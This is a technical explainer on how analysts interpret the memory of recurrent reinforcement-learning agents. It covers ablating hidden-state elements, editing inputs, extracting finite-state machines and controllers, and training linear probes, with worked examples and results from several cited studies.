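Suppose element 7 switches when the agent sees the health pack but has no weight in the action layer. Once the agent has the red armor, element 7 affects element 12, which steers the agent back to the health pack. If the program masks only the action layer's copy, erasing element 7 changes nothing, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't need it. Either of the other masks prevents the information about the health pack from reaching element 12.

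An analyst can use a recording to calculate the immediate effect of masking an element of the new hidden state. The mask subtracts the element's value times its weight for each action from that action's score, much like removing one of the contributions in DynamicsExplorer. For example, an element at −0.8 with a weight of 1.5 for "left" and −0.5 for "right" lowers the score of "left" by 1.2 and raises that of "right" by 0.4 while it is present. If "right" was ahead by 1.0, erasing the element puts "left" ahead by 0.6. The agent then turns the other way and sees different pictures, so the rest of the recording no longer applies.

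In the Doom article, Jaunet and colleagues write that erased elements are always zero and that the model uses the masked vector to choose its action. The mask therefore can't apply only to the old hidden state, because an erased element would then get a new value at every step. They don't specify whether the next step receives the masked vector or the original one.

The experiment reduces the agent's memory only if the zeros carry forward. In that case, the erased elements have no effect, and a designer could delete them and their weights to get a smaller network that behaves identically. If the original vector carries forward instead, the agent can still store information in all 32 elements, and the mask only limits what the action layer can use directly.

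Masking the old hidden state would help explain why an agent hits walls. The erased elements could no longer hold anything from earlier steps but could still respond to the current picture. If the agent avoided walls with this mask but hit them when the program also masked the new state, the missing information was probably about the present. Lee and colleagues ran a test of this kind, masking the entire memory.

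### Is half the memory enough?

Jaunet and colleagues also tested a larger agent, with 512 memory elements. It played the simpler game from the experts' demonstration, in which the agent must keep collecting health packs to survive. They ranked the elements by ACTIVATION, kept the top 256 and multiplied the rest by zero. The table gives each version's averages over 100 episodes.

| Memory | Steps survived | Health packs collected | Poison collected | Health |
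|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 503.98 | 37.56 | 4.28 | 81.47 |
| Half | 493.92 | 37.88 | 4.66 | 81.61 |

From these similar results, Jaunet and colleagues drew the hypothesis that at least 256 of the elements are nonessential.

The experiment gives some evidence that the agent didn't rely heavily on faint elements, whose small contributions can add up and decide an action. If it had, it should have done much worse with half of its memory erased, but it didn't, at least in this game.

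However, the table gives no measure of spread, so we can't tell how precise the averages are. If the game stops at 525 steps, as the k-items task does, the agent fell short of the limit by an average of 21 steps with its full memory and 31 with half. If every early death came at step 300, about 9 of the 100 episodes with full memory ended early, compared with 14 of the 100 with half. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. The result is therefore as compatible with a true loss of 20 steps per episode, twice the observed loss, as it is with no loss.

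With half its memory, the agent also collected 9 percent more poison, even though its episodes were slightly shorter. It collected a few more health packs too, so it may have become a little worse at telling the two apart. But if the agent runs into poison at independent, random moments, a difference this large in the poison collected would arise by chance about one time in five.

Running more episodes would narrow these ranges. Running both versions from the same starting positions with the same arrangement of items would also narrow them, because an unusually hard arrangement would then affect both averages. Jaunet and colleagues don't say whether they did this.

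The experiment also needed a comparison with a random half of the memory. If the agent played equally well with 256 randomly chosen elements, the ACTIVATION ranking would be no better than random selection at finding the elements that matter. Keeping only the 256 weakest elements would be even more informative. If the agent still played well, either half would be enough by itself, and calling only the weaker half nonessential would be misleading.

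Another useful baseline would be an agent with its entire memory masked between steps. In this game, an agent might do well by heading for the nearest health pack it can see, which requires little memory. Even after the reduction, the agent still had 256 memory elements, twice as many as the k-items agent has in total. Erasing half of the k-items agent's memory would be a harder test, because its task requires keeping track of which item comes next. The researchers could then check which wrong items it picks up, since an agent that has lost track of its progress should fail differently from one that steers badly.

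### Why zero may be the wrong replacement

For many memory elements, zero is either an abnormal value or a meaningful one, so "erasing" an element by setting it to zero may still leave it carrying information.

An element that stays at 0.9 throughout every episode, like the constant element A in the sorting example, carries no information about the episode. But if its weight for "forward" is 2, it adds 1.8 to the score of "forward" at every step, and training will have adjusted the other weights to this constant bonus. Setting the element to zero removes the bonus, so the agent may start turning where it should walk straight. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that the element stores something important.

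Replacing the element with its average avoids this mistake. The element is always 0.9, so the replacement changes nothing, and the analyst correctly concludes that the element's variation doesn't matter. The contributions in DynamicsExplorer work similarly, because removing a component returns it to its average instead of setting the underlying elements to zero.

The average is less suitable for a flag. If a flag is at −0.8 for three quarters of the steps and at 0.8 for the rest, its average is −0.4. Neither −0.4 nor zero occurs in normal play. Because the network wasn't trained on such values, the agent's behavior may reveal little about how it normally uses the flag.

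Zero is a normal value for the element that Expert 3 singled out in DRLViz, which was gray (close to zero) until the agent had seen an armor. Setting it to zero late in an episode may therefore falsely signal that the agent has seen no armor. If the agent then searched for the green armor again, that would be evidence that it uses the element. But it would be responding to false information, and it might behave differently if the information were simply missing.

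An analyst can also replace an element with a value it had in another episode. The network has encountered that value before, but it may conflict with the rest of the memory. An analyst who picks the value for its presumed meaning is writing to the memory rather than erasing part of it.

Any value used to replace a memory element can cause side effects, so trying more than one is worthwhile. If setting the element to zero harms the agent but setting it to its average does not, the element may only have been adding a constant. If both harm the agent, the agent more likely depends on how the element varies.

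### When one element can replace another

An element may be important even if the agent plays equally well without it, because the memory can be redundant. Jaunet and colleagues cite Expert 1's two elements, which were both blue during the search for the soul-sphere, as an example of this redundancy.

Suppose that both elements are at −0.7 during this period and the agent heads for the soul-sphere whenever their sum is below −0.5.

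| Erased elements | Sum | Does the agent head for the soul-sphere? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.4 | Yes |
| Either one | −0.7 | Yes |
| Both | 0 | No |

If two memory elements store the same fact, erasing one element at a time would make both look unnecessary. Testing every pair would reveal their role, but 128 elements form 8,128 pairs, which would take 812,800 episodes at 100 episodes per pair. A fact might also be stored in three or more elements, and there are 341,376 possible groups of three.

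One shortcut is to group elements with similar histories and erase one group at a time. The one-dimensional t-SNE ordering in DRLViz, which puzzled two of the three experts, would be a good way to find these groups. They would only be a starting point, because elements with similar histories can still affect the agent differently.

Erasing elements for only part of the episode can also make the test more specific. The mask in the Doom article covers the whole episode, so it can't show when the agent needs an element. For Expert 1's pair, an analyst could start erasing when the agent collects the health pack. If the agent relies on the pair to search for the soul-sphere next, it should then ignore the soul-sphere or look for the wrong item. Erasing the pair only during the search for the green armor should make no difference, because both elements are normally near zero then. If it did make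 a difference, Expert 1's interpretation would be incomplete.

The comparison becomes harder once the erasure has changed an action. In their paper on *VISITOR*, a tool for comparing agents, Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) point out that an analyst fully controls only the starting state of an episode, because later states depend on the agent's policy. An agent that misses one turn because of an erased element may spend the next 100 steps in a different part of the maze. Its later mistakes may come from the unfamiliar surroundings, so the first few decisions after the erasure are the easiest to interpret.

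### Changing what the agent sees

Ablation can show that an agent uses a memory element, but not what that element responds to. An analyst can investigate what it responds to by changing the agent's input. In *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues present DRLIVE, an interactive system that lets analysts make such changes for recurrent agents trained on Atari games.

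DRLIVE first shows the user a visual summary of a long game. The user can then sort the recurrent network's values by several metrics to find cells worth examining, and change the input to see what a cell has captured or stored. Because DRLIVE covers both the hidden state and the cell state, it could reveal information that an LSTM holds in its cell state while the output gate is nearly closed, which DynamicsExplorer would miss.

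According to Metz and colleagues, DRLIVE also includes line charts of the reward and plots that place similar game screens or similar hidden states close together. Comparing the screen plot with the hidden-state plot could show an analyst where to look for memory. If two steps are close together in the first but far apart in the second, the agent may have seen almost the same screen after different events. Metz and colleagues add that both DRLViz and DRLIVE rely on a fairly small hidden state, so their designs may not suit much larger memories.

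Wang and colleagues distinguish the static information in a game screen from the dynamic information that the recurrent network has to memorize. In a game with a bouncing ball, for example, one screen shows the ball's position but not its direction. If a cell's activation is high whenever the ball is on the right and moving right, the cell could be responding to the position, the direction or both. To find out, an analyst could keep the current screen and edit the previous ones so that the ball seems to have come from the other side. The activation should change clearly if the cell responds to direction, and hardly at all if it responds only to position.

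The edited screen has to look reasonably normal. If an analyst covers the ball with a black square, the cell may react to the square rather than to the ball's absence. Covering an area of the same size elsewhere would show how much of the response comes from the edit. Replacing one familiar object with another is often better, because both pictures could occur in the game.

Wang and colleagues report that studies with several deep learning experts confirmed that the system is effective. But a cell that responds reliably to a change in the input may not influence the agent's actions. To show that the agent uses the cell, an analyst would have to combine the input change with an ablation or another change to the memory.

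### Changing an earlier picture

An element that stores an old fact may hardly respond to the current picture, because a nearly closed update gate protects the fact. If the gate is at 0.02 and an edited picture moves the candidate value from −0.9 to 0.9, the element changes by only 0.036. The element would look insensitive to the input even though its contents came from an earlier picture. To test it, an analyst has to edit the earlier picture that the fact came from.

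Changing the input could help settle the experts' claim that the k-items agent doesn't store where it has seen items. In an earlier example, the soul-sphere was in view from step 40 to step 44, and the agent turned toward it at step 200. An analyst could feed the recorded pictures through the network twice, once unchanged and once with the soul-sphere painted out of those five pictures. Both runs would receive the same pictures from step 45 on, so any remaining difference between their hidden states would have to come from the five edited pictures.

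The fixed recording is important because if the agent chose its own path, the two versions might soon see different parts of the maze, and their memories would differ for that reason alone. Replaying the pictures is enough for the k-items agent, but for the ball-in-maze agent the analyst would also have to replay the actions and rewards that its LSTM receives.

Suppose that seeing the soul-sphere changes one element by 1.6 at step 44, and that the candidate values afterwards are the same whether or not the agent saw it. By step 200, the difference shrinks to about 0.07 with a constant update gate of 0.02, but only to about 1.37 with a gate of 0.001.

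The analyst can compare all 128 elements this way without knowing how the agent might have stored the sighting. If the two hidden states were identical at step 200, the agent would have no record of this sighting. If they differed, some trace of the soul-sphere would remain, but the analyst would not know whether it included a position. The analyst could then paint the soul-sphere into a different part of the earlier pictures to test whether the trace depends on where the agent saw it, and erase the elements that differ to test whether the agent needs them to find the soul-sphere again.

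## Can a long episode be reduced to a diagram of a few states?

A heat map of the memory needs at least one pixel for every number it shows. DRLViz's developers estimate that its heat map reaches this limit at about 1,200 steps and 1,000 memory elements. The k-items agent stays well below both figures, but an Atari game can last thousands of steps. If a game takes 6,000 steps and the heat map is 1,200 pixels wide, each column of pixels must represent five steps. Averaging them would turn a one-step jump from 0 to 0.9 into a faint 0.18. Principal components, which DynamicsExplorer uses, reduce the number of rows but not the number of steps.

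The DRLViz paper suggests summarizing an expert's findings as a state chart, in which each state stands for a local strategy such as reaching an item. Other researchers have tried to extract such a chart from the network automatically, and some to show many long episodes on a single map.

### Many episodes on one map

VISITOR, the tool that Metz and colleagues built for comparing agents, draws each step as a dot and each episode as a line through its dots. It places the dots with UMAP, a method that, like t-SNE, tends to put similar points close together. All recorded episodes, including those from different agents and stages of training, share one map, so a region means the same thing in each. When zoomed out, the user sees only where the dots are dense. Zooming in reveals the lines and then the game screens.

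One view simplifies the map further by merging dots that lie within a set distance of each other, bundling the lines that connect the same merged dots, and coloring the places where lines split or join. Another view places a map of the network's activations beside the map of the game screens and connects the two dots that belong to the same step.

Eight experts tried VISITOR on three Atari games. Five of them looked at 25 episodes of Seaquest, in which the agent steers a submarine that has to surface for oxygen. The episodes came from five stages of training. Four of the five experts identified refilling oxygen as the skill that separated the later agents from the untrained one. Only two noticed that the submarine has to collect divers before it can refill.

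This study provides no evidence about recurrent memory. Metz and colleagues designed VISITOR to work with any kind of network, and they don't describe any of their agents as recurrent. They say they trained the Breakout agent with PPO, but PPO works with or without recurrence.

A recurrent agent would also make the merged view harder to interpret, because it can respond to the same picture in different ways. If VISITOR merged steps with the same picture, the view would show a split that the picture doesn't explain, and the user would have to look for the reason in the activation map.

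### From hidden states to a state machine

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) converts the recurrent network itself into a small diagram of a Moore machine. A Moore machine has a finite number of states, one action for each state, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of state and observation.

The method starts with a trained agent and records its hidden states $h_t$ and the features $f_t$ that the agent extracts from each observation. In Atari games, the agent plays normally for a random number of steps and then makes 30 percent of its moves at random, so that the recordings cover more situations.

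Next they train two autoencoders, one on the hidden states and one on the features. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer, the bottleneck. Here each unit of the bottleneck can only take the value −1, 0 or 1. With $E$ for the part before the bottleneck and $D$ for the part after it, the output is

$$b(x) = D(\text{quantize}(E(x)))$$

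Rounding to three values causes two problems in training. A tiny change in the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Koul and colleagues therefore ignore the rounding when they compute gradients. The usual $\tanh$ function is also steep around zero, which makes it hard for a unit to settle there, so they replace it with

$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

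An input of 0.2 gives 0.20 with $\tanh$ but only 0.03 with $\phi$, while an input of 2 still gives 0.95.

They then insert both autoencoders into the agent, so that every hidden state and every feature vector passes through a bottleneck. The agent may play worse because the reconstruction is imperfect. If it does, they retrain the modified network to match the original agent's action probabilities.

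The modified agent plays again while a program lists every code that appears in the two bottlenecks. If there are $p$ memory codes and $q$ observation codes, the program fills in a $p \times q$ table that gives the next memory code for each pair. A bottleneck of 64 units allows about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ codes, but a Pong agent used only about 380 of them.

Finally, an algorithm merges equivalent states. Two states are equivalent if they have the same action and each observation takes both to equivalent states. The algorithm also merges observations that always have the same effect. The resulting table can be drawn as a graph, with a circle for each state and an arrow for each transition.

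### A two-item example

Suppose an agent has to collect green armor and then red armor. To keep the example small, assume its only actions are "seek green", "seek red" and "stop", and each observation shows only whether the agent has just touched an item. A bottleneck with two units might produce five memory codes.

| Memory code | Action | Nothing touched | Green touched | Red touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
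| A = (0, 0) | Seek green | B | C | – |
| B = (0, −1) | Seek green | A | C | – |
| C = (1, −1) | Seek red | D | – | E |
| D = (1, 0) | Seek red | C | – | E |
| E = (1, 1) | Stop | E | – | – |

The dashes mark combinations that never occurred in the recording. The algorithm first groups the codes by action, which gives {A, B}, {C, D} and {E}. It then checks whether the codes in each group lead to the same groups. A and B lead to each other when the agent touches nothing, and both lead to C when it touches the green armor, so they can merge. C and D pass the same test.

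| State | Action | Nothing touched | Green touched | Red touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seek green | 1 | 2 | – |
| 2 | Seek red | 2 | – | 3 |
| 3 | Stop | 3 | – | – |

Whether the second unit of the bottleneck is 0 or −1 never affects the agent's action. The agent still needs the unit, because its value of 1 is all that separates state 3 from state 2.

The diagram would be larger for an agent that chooses between movements. Each state of a Moore machine has only one action, so an agent that both walks forward and turns left while looking for a piece of armor needs at least two states for each search. The number of states depends on the variety of the agent's actions as well as what it remembers.

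### How small did the machines become?

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on tasks for which they knew the correct machine. In one family of tasks, the environment is in one of four hidden modes, and the agent has to choose the matching action. In one version, Amnesia, every observation reveals the mode. In Blind, the observations reveal nothing, but the modes follow a fixed schedule, so the agent has to count steps. In Tracker, the observation reveals the mode only when a new one begins, so the agent has to remember it and count until the next change.

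The method recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 tests, with four states for Amnesia and ten for each of the others. The exception was a Tracker machine with 50 states instead of ten, which still chose the right action 98 percent of the time.

Small errors also inflated the machines for seven standard grammars, where the network has to accept or reject strings of zeros and ones. For a grammar that requires an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, a bottleneck of 16 units produced a four-state machine with perfect accuracy, while a bottleneck of eight units produced a 115-state machine that was 96 percent accurate. So a diagram can be large because the memory is complicated or because the quantization is slightly wrong.

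For Atari games, no one knew the correct machine in advance. The ranges below cover four combinations of bottleneck sizes.

| Game | Original agent's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
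| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

In Freeway, the agent moved up at every step. The Bowling machine had many states but only one observation code, so it played a fixed sequence that ended in a loop, regardless of what was on the screen. In Pong, each observation led to the same state regardless of the previous state, and Koul and colleagues concluded that the agent did not need its memory.

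The machines for Breakout and Space Invaders are poor descriptions of the original agents. In Breakout, the agent has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, but the machine never did so and ran out of time. This moment is rare in the recordings, so a bottleneck can lose it with little effect on its average error. Before retraining, the modified Breakout agents scored only 25 to 85 points, so most of their later score came from retraining. This makes it less certain that their codes reflect how the original agent used its memory.

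### What merging hides

Two of the method's inventors later criticized its last step, the merging of states. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that merging grouped unrelated situations together. In Boxing, one merged state covered moments when the agent was landing a punch, taking one, or standing apart from its opponent. The merged machine still chose the right actions, but people could not say what its states meant.

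The blanks in the transition table help explain this. Koul and colleagues cite a merging method for incomplete tables that treats a blank as compatible with any entry. Suppose an agent's entire episode consists of the actions left, left, right, left, with the observation codes $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ in between. No two of the three "left" states have an entry for the same observation, so the algorithm can merge them. The resulting diagram has two states. The agent stays in "left" after $o_1$, moves to "right" after $o_2$, and returns to "left" after $o_3$.

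The recording fits two explanations equally well: the agent may watch the screen to decide when to turn, as this diagram suggests, or it may follow a fixed list of four actions.

Something similar seems to have happened in Boxing. Before merging, one machine had 1,274 states and 1,270 observation codes, so nearly all of the 1.6 million cells in its table were blank. It had no decision points, which are states where the observation determines what comes next. After merging, it had 19 states, all of them decision points.

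The same problem weakens the conclusion about Pong. One of the Pong machines had 373 states and 372 observation codes before merging. If almost every code occurs at only one moment of the game, the code identifies that moment, and a merged machine can select the next action without any memory. The three-state diagram therefore shows that the recorded game can be reproduced without memory, but not that the original network didn't use its memory.

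Danesh and colleagues propose simplifying the unmerged machine without removing its decision points. They replace each unbranched chain of states with a single arrow labeled with the chain's length. They also unroll loops that the agent goes through only once per visit, combine parallel arrows between the same two states, and shorten the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. The machine behaves the same, and the diagram shows where an observation can change what it does.

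### Do the observations matter?

To see what distinguishes two branches, Danesh and colleagues take a game screen that leads to each, $o_1$ and $o_2$, and find the bottleneck units that differ between them. For the value $f$ of such a unit just before rounding, they calculate a contribution $S_i$ for every pixel, such that

$$\sum_i S_i(o_1, o_2) = f(o_1) - f(o_2)$$

The contributions add up to the difference the analyst wants to explain. An ordinary saliency map covers a single picture and doesn't compare it with the alternative.

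After simplification, a Pong machine had one decision point, which it reached once per round and which led into three possible loops. The machine chose a loop based on where the ball started, which differs very slightly between odd and even rounds. The two screens that Danesh and colleagues compared looked almost identical. The pixels that mattered most were around the ball and the tips of the paddles, so a person might wrongly conclude that the agent was following the ball.

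Danesh and colleagues then tested whether the choice affected the score. They removed one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the machine down the most common branch instead. If this didn't hurt the score, they left the branch out. The table gives the results for the smaller of two bottleneck sizes.

| Task | Decision points before merging | After merging instead | After removing branches | Score before and after removal |
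|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5 | 5 | 0 | 60, 60 |
| Boxing | 0 | 19 | 0 | 100, 100 |
| Breakout | 4 | 8 | 0 | 404, 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 43 | 21 | 0 | 3,060, 3,060 |
| Pong | 0 | 3 | 0 | 21, 21 |
| Seaquest | 46 | 16 | 0 | 2,580, 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 102 | 30 | 0 | 1,820, 1,820 |
| CartPole | 6 | 2 | 2 | 500, 500 |
| Acrobot | 9 | 3 | 2 | −77.1, −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 | 41 | 184 | 180.4, 172.2 |

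In all seven Atari games, the machine could play without using the screen at all, with no drop in score. Its memory only had to track its place in a fixed sequence of actions. Agents trained with another algorithm, R2D2, gave the same result, including a Seaquest agent that scored about 381,000.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that the Pong agent needed the screen but no memory, because these versions of the games contain no randomness. If every game unfolds in the same way, the step number determines the screen and a distinctive screen determines the step number, so a machine can play from either one.

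The lack of randomness also limits what the result means. A list of actions copied from a winning game will win again, so a solution that ignores the screen always exists. Danesh and colleagues accept this, but argue that a trained network should still be expected to make meaningful use of the screen. Their test shows that the branches were unnecessary for the score in one unchanging game. The original network did respond to the screen at those branches, and the test can't show how well the fixed sequence would perform if the game changed.

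The observations mattered in the other three tasks, which include randomness. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart from varying starting positions. Its final machine switches from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold. The Lunar Lander machine kept 184 of its 195 decision points, too many for a concise description.

When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, different episodes had few states in common, so the machines were no longer easy to analyze. The researchers suggest that the quantization may be inadequate, or that the agents store many separate action sequences and follow whichever fits best. The k-items maze also changes with every episode, so no fixed list of actions can solve it, but episodes might still share few states in a machine extracted from its agent.

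### Distilling an agent into a controller

A small machine can be useful even if nobody reads it, because a computer can calculate its performance exactly. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) adapted the bottleneck method for this purpose in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*. Their tasks have a finite set of observations, so they only had to quantize the hidden state. A bottleneck of three units gives up to 27 memory states, or nodes, and each additional unit triples that maximum.

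In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) regard this rapid growth as a weakness of the bottleneck. They also object that the bottleneck doesn't allow random transitions between nodes, and that the gradients are biased because they ignore the rounding. Their system, Lexpop, trains an agent with a 32-element LSTM, records about a million steps of its play and fits a finite-state controller to the observations and actions.

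They fit the controller in two ways. Alergia, an existing algorithm, arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches whose continuations are statistically similar. Their own method trains a second network whose memory has to be close to a choice of one node from a fixed number. With $p$ for the scores of the nodes, $g$ for random noise and $\tau$ for a number called the temperature, it computes

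$$y = \text{softmax}\big((p + g)/\tau\big)$$

Without the noise, three nodes with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the first node gets more than 0.9999 of the weight. Lowering the temperature during training moves the network toward choosing a single node while keeping the gradients usable.

In the finished controller, the node $n$ and the observation $z$ together determine the probability $\delta$ of each action and the probability $\eta$ of each next node. Since the rules of the environment are known, its expected total reward from state $s$ satisfies

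$$V(s,n) = \sum_a \delta(a \mid n,z)\Big[R(s,a) + \sum_{s',n'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\eta(n' \mid n,z)\,V(s',n')\Big]$$

A program can solve these equations for every pair of state and node, but not for the LSTM agent, whose memory can take infinitely many values. Hudák and colleagues therefore estimate that agent's performance from simulations. In the table, higher values are better, and the values for the last three tasks are probabilities of reaching a target.

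| Task | States in the environment | LSTM agent | Alergia controller (average nodes) | Second-network controller (3 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
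| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

The three-node controllers come within 5 percent of the LSTM agent on all seven tasks. On five of them, they also beat SAYNT, a leading planning program that Hudák and colleagues used for comparison.

Hudák and colleagues set a maximum of three nodes for these tasks, so a three-node diagram doesn't show that the LSTM's memory has three states. They also gave the second network larger layers than the agent's, so that it could reproduce as much of the policy as possible without memory. A comparison with a one-node controller, which has no memory, would show how much the other two nodes contribute.

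The controller may also earn the same reward as the agent while behaving differently. If two routes to a target are equally good, a controller that always goes left has the same value as an agent that always goes right. Hudák and colleagues train the controller to match the agent's actions but judge it by its value. Measuring how faithfully it copies the agent would also require checking how often the two choose the same action after the same history.

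The older method has an advantage for reading a memory, because each of its unmerged states is a code for hidden states that an analyst can look up. Lexpop doesn't use the LSTM's internals, so its nodes may not correspond to anything inside the network. Its controllers may also be hard to read. The one for evade-n17 has only three nodes, but the task has about 158,000 observations, so a full table of the controller's behavior would have about 474,000 entries.

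Small controllers lost more performance when a single agent had to handle many versions of a task. In one task, the agent had to avoid moving obstacles across 7,056 variants, and the performance gap between agent and controller widened as the agent improved. Hudák and colleagues repeated the extraction with a continuous memory instead of nodes, and this copy performed as well as the agent. They concluded that the ten-node limit on the controller's memory had caused the gap.

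## Can the contents be decoded and rewritten?

To find out what an agent's memory contains, an analyst can train a probe, a small model that predicts a known fact from the hidden state, such as whether the agent has collected the red armor or where it last saw the soul-sphere. If the probe predicts correctly in new episodes, the hidden state contains information about that fact, even if nobody could spot it in a heat map. The analyst can also use the trained probe in reverse to write a different value into the memory and see whether the agent acts on it.

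### How a linear probe works

For a fact with several possible values, a linear probe gives each value $k$ a score and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, and the analyst trains only the probe's weights $w_k$ and $b_k$. The agent's network stays frozen.

A probe can pick up facts that the agent spreads over many elements. Suppose that ten elements each shift by 0.1 when the agent collects the red armor, but each also fluctuates independently by about 0.2 from step to step. A rule based on one element would be right about 60 percent of the time. The sum of all ten shifts by 1.0 and fluctuates by only about 0.63, so a rule based on the sum would be right 79 percent of the time. With 40 elements, it would be right 94 percent of the time.

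A linear probe misses facts that depend on combinations of elements. For example, if two elements are each at 0.8 or −0.8, the agent has the red armor whenever their signs agree, and all four combinations are equally common, the probe can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half. A small neural network could find the rule. But a more powerful probe may also work out facts that the agent never computes, so most researchers start with a linear one.

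### Did the memory contain the fact, or did the probe learn it?

Suppose an analyst trains a probe on the 20 recordings from the DRLViz study to find out whether the k-items agent remembers where the soul-sphere is. The soul-sphere stays in one place for a whole episode, so there are only 20 positions to learn, and the probe has 128 weights for each coordinate. The hidden states of an episode probably have something in common, since the agent keeps passing the same walls. The probe could use this to identify the episode and return the matching position. It would then score very well on other steps from the same 20 episodes, even if the agent remembers nothing about the soul-sphere.

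The test therefore needs episodes that were not used in training. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, used 70 percent of the episodes for training and the rest for testing.

A high score can also reflect how common one answer is. If a fact is false at 90 percent of steps, a probe that always answers "false" is right 90 percent of the time. Allchin therefore reports how much of the remaining room for improvement a probe uses:

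$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1 - \text{majority}}$$

where "majority" is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A probe with 92 percent accuracy in this example has a recovery of only 0.2.

A probe can also succeed without memory when the soul-sphere is in view, because the current picture shows its direction. The analyst should therefore use steps at which the soul-sphere is out of view, and compare episodes in which the agent has already seen it with episodes in which it hasn't. If the probe succeeds in the second group, it must be using something other than a stored sighting, such as a record of the places the agent has searched without finding it.

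Hewitt and Liang proposed a further check, called selectivity, in 2019. The analyst gives each kind of input an arbitrary label and trains the same type of probe to predict these labels, which it can only do by memorizing them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real fact minus its accuracy on the arbitrary labels. A probe that scores 95 percent on the real fact and 90 percent on the arbitrary labels has a selectivity of 5 points. One that scores 85 and 52 percent has a selectivity of 33 points, so it provides better evidence about the memory despite its lower accuracy on the real fact.

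Allchin applied this check along with the others. In a preliminary version of the experiment with a language model, probes for a five-state counter had selectivities between 0.26 and 0.59, so they decoded much more than memorization could explain.

### Probing a memory when the true state is known

A probe is easier to judge when the experimenter knows what the agent should remember. Allchin built tasks like this from small state machines called finite automata. In the parity task, each episode is a sequence of zeros and ones, and the agent earns 1 if the sequence contains an even number of ones. At each step the agent has a one-half chance of choosing the symbol, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the automaton's state, so it has to remember whether the number of ones so far is even or odd.

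Before training any agent by reward, Allchin trained a GRU directly to predict the state. It was right every time, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. So when a probe fails on a GRU agent, the cause is not the network's capacity. The table shows some results for agents trained by reward with two algorithms, A2C and PPO.

| Task | Algorithm | Reward, as a share of the best possible | Probe accuracy above the majority answer |
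|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | A2C | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Number divisible by 3 | A2C | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Number divisible by 3 | PPO | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Sequence ends with 1000 | PPO | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Valid product-code checksum | PPO | 0.18 | 0.03 |

Random play would earn 0.67 on parity, so the A2C agent learned nothing useful there. The last two agents both earn far less than they could, but for different reasons, which an engineer could not tell from the rewards alone. The probe could read the state from the memory of the first of these agents, but the agent failed to use it to make good choices. The memory of the second had no readable record of the state.

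Allchin then tested 153 randomly generated automata. On 106 of them, the linear probe recovered less than half of the available accuracy. Replacing it with a small neural network reduced this number only to 103, so the probe's linearity was seldom the reason for the failures. In two of the 106 cases, the agent still earned at least 85 percent of the best possible reward, which shows that an agent can do well without a readable record of the state.

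The agent's own behavior can also make a probe look better than it is. A good agent steers the automaton toward certain states, so some situations appear in the recordings much more often than others. On a task with five states, recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26 when Allchin took the test data from random play. The k-items agent would cause a similar problem because it usually collects the items in order, which makes elapsed time a fair guide to its progress. A probe for "has the red armor" might be detecting a signal that tracks elapsed time, like the one Reveron-Fonseca found in an LSTM agent.

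An agent may not use a fact in its decisions even if the probe reads that fact correctly. To test this, Allchin changed the network's activations along the probe's direction and checked whether the agent switched to the action that suited the new state. As a control, he made changes of the same size in random directions, which produced the switch 4 to 7 percent of the time. Of five agents that had learned to make a sequence end with 101, three switched more often than this, up to 47 percent of the time. The other two did not, so there is no evidence that they used what the probe had found.

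### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) looked for spatial memory in agents that could know their surroundings only through memory. The agents had to reach a point such as "5 meters north, 2 meters west" in simulated copies of real houses. At each of up to 2,000 steps, they could move forward 0.25 meters, turn 10 degrees or stop. The agents were blind and received only the coordinates of the goal and their own position and heading relative to the start.

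These LSTM agents reached the goal in 95.1 percent of episodes in houses they had never been in, and their paths were about 63 percent as efficient as the shortest ones. They mostly moved along walls, which makes sense if they can only locate obstacles by bumping into them. Agents without memory almost never reached the goal.

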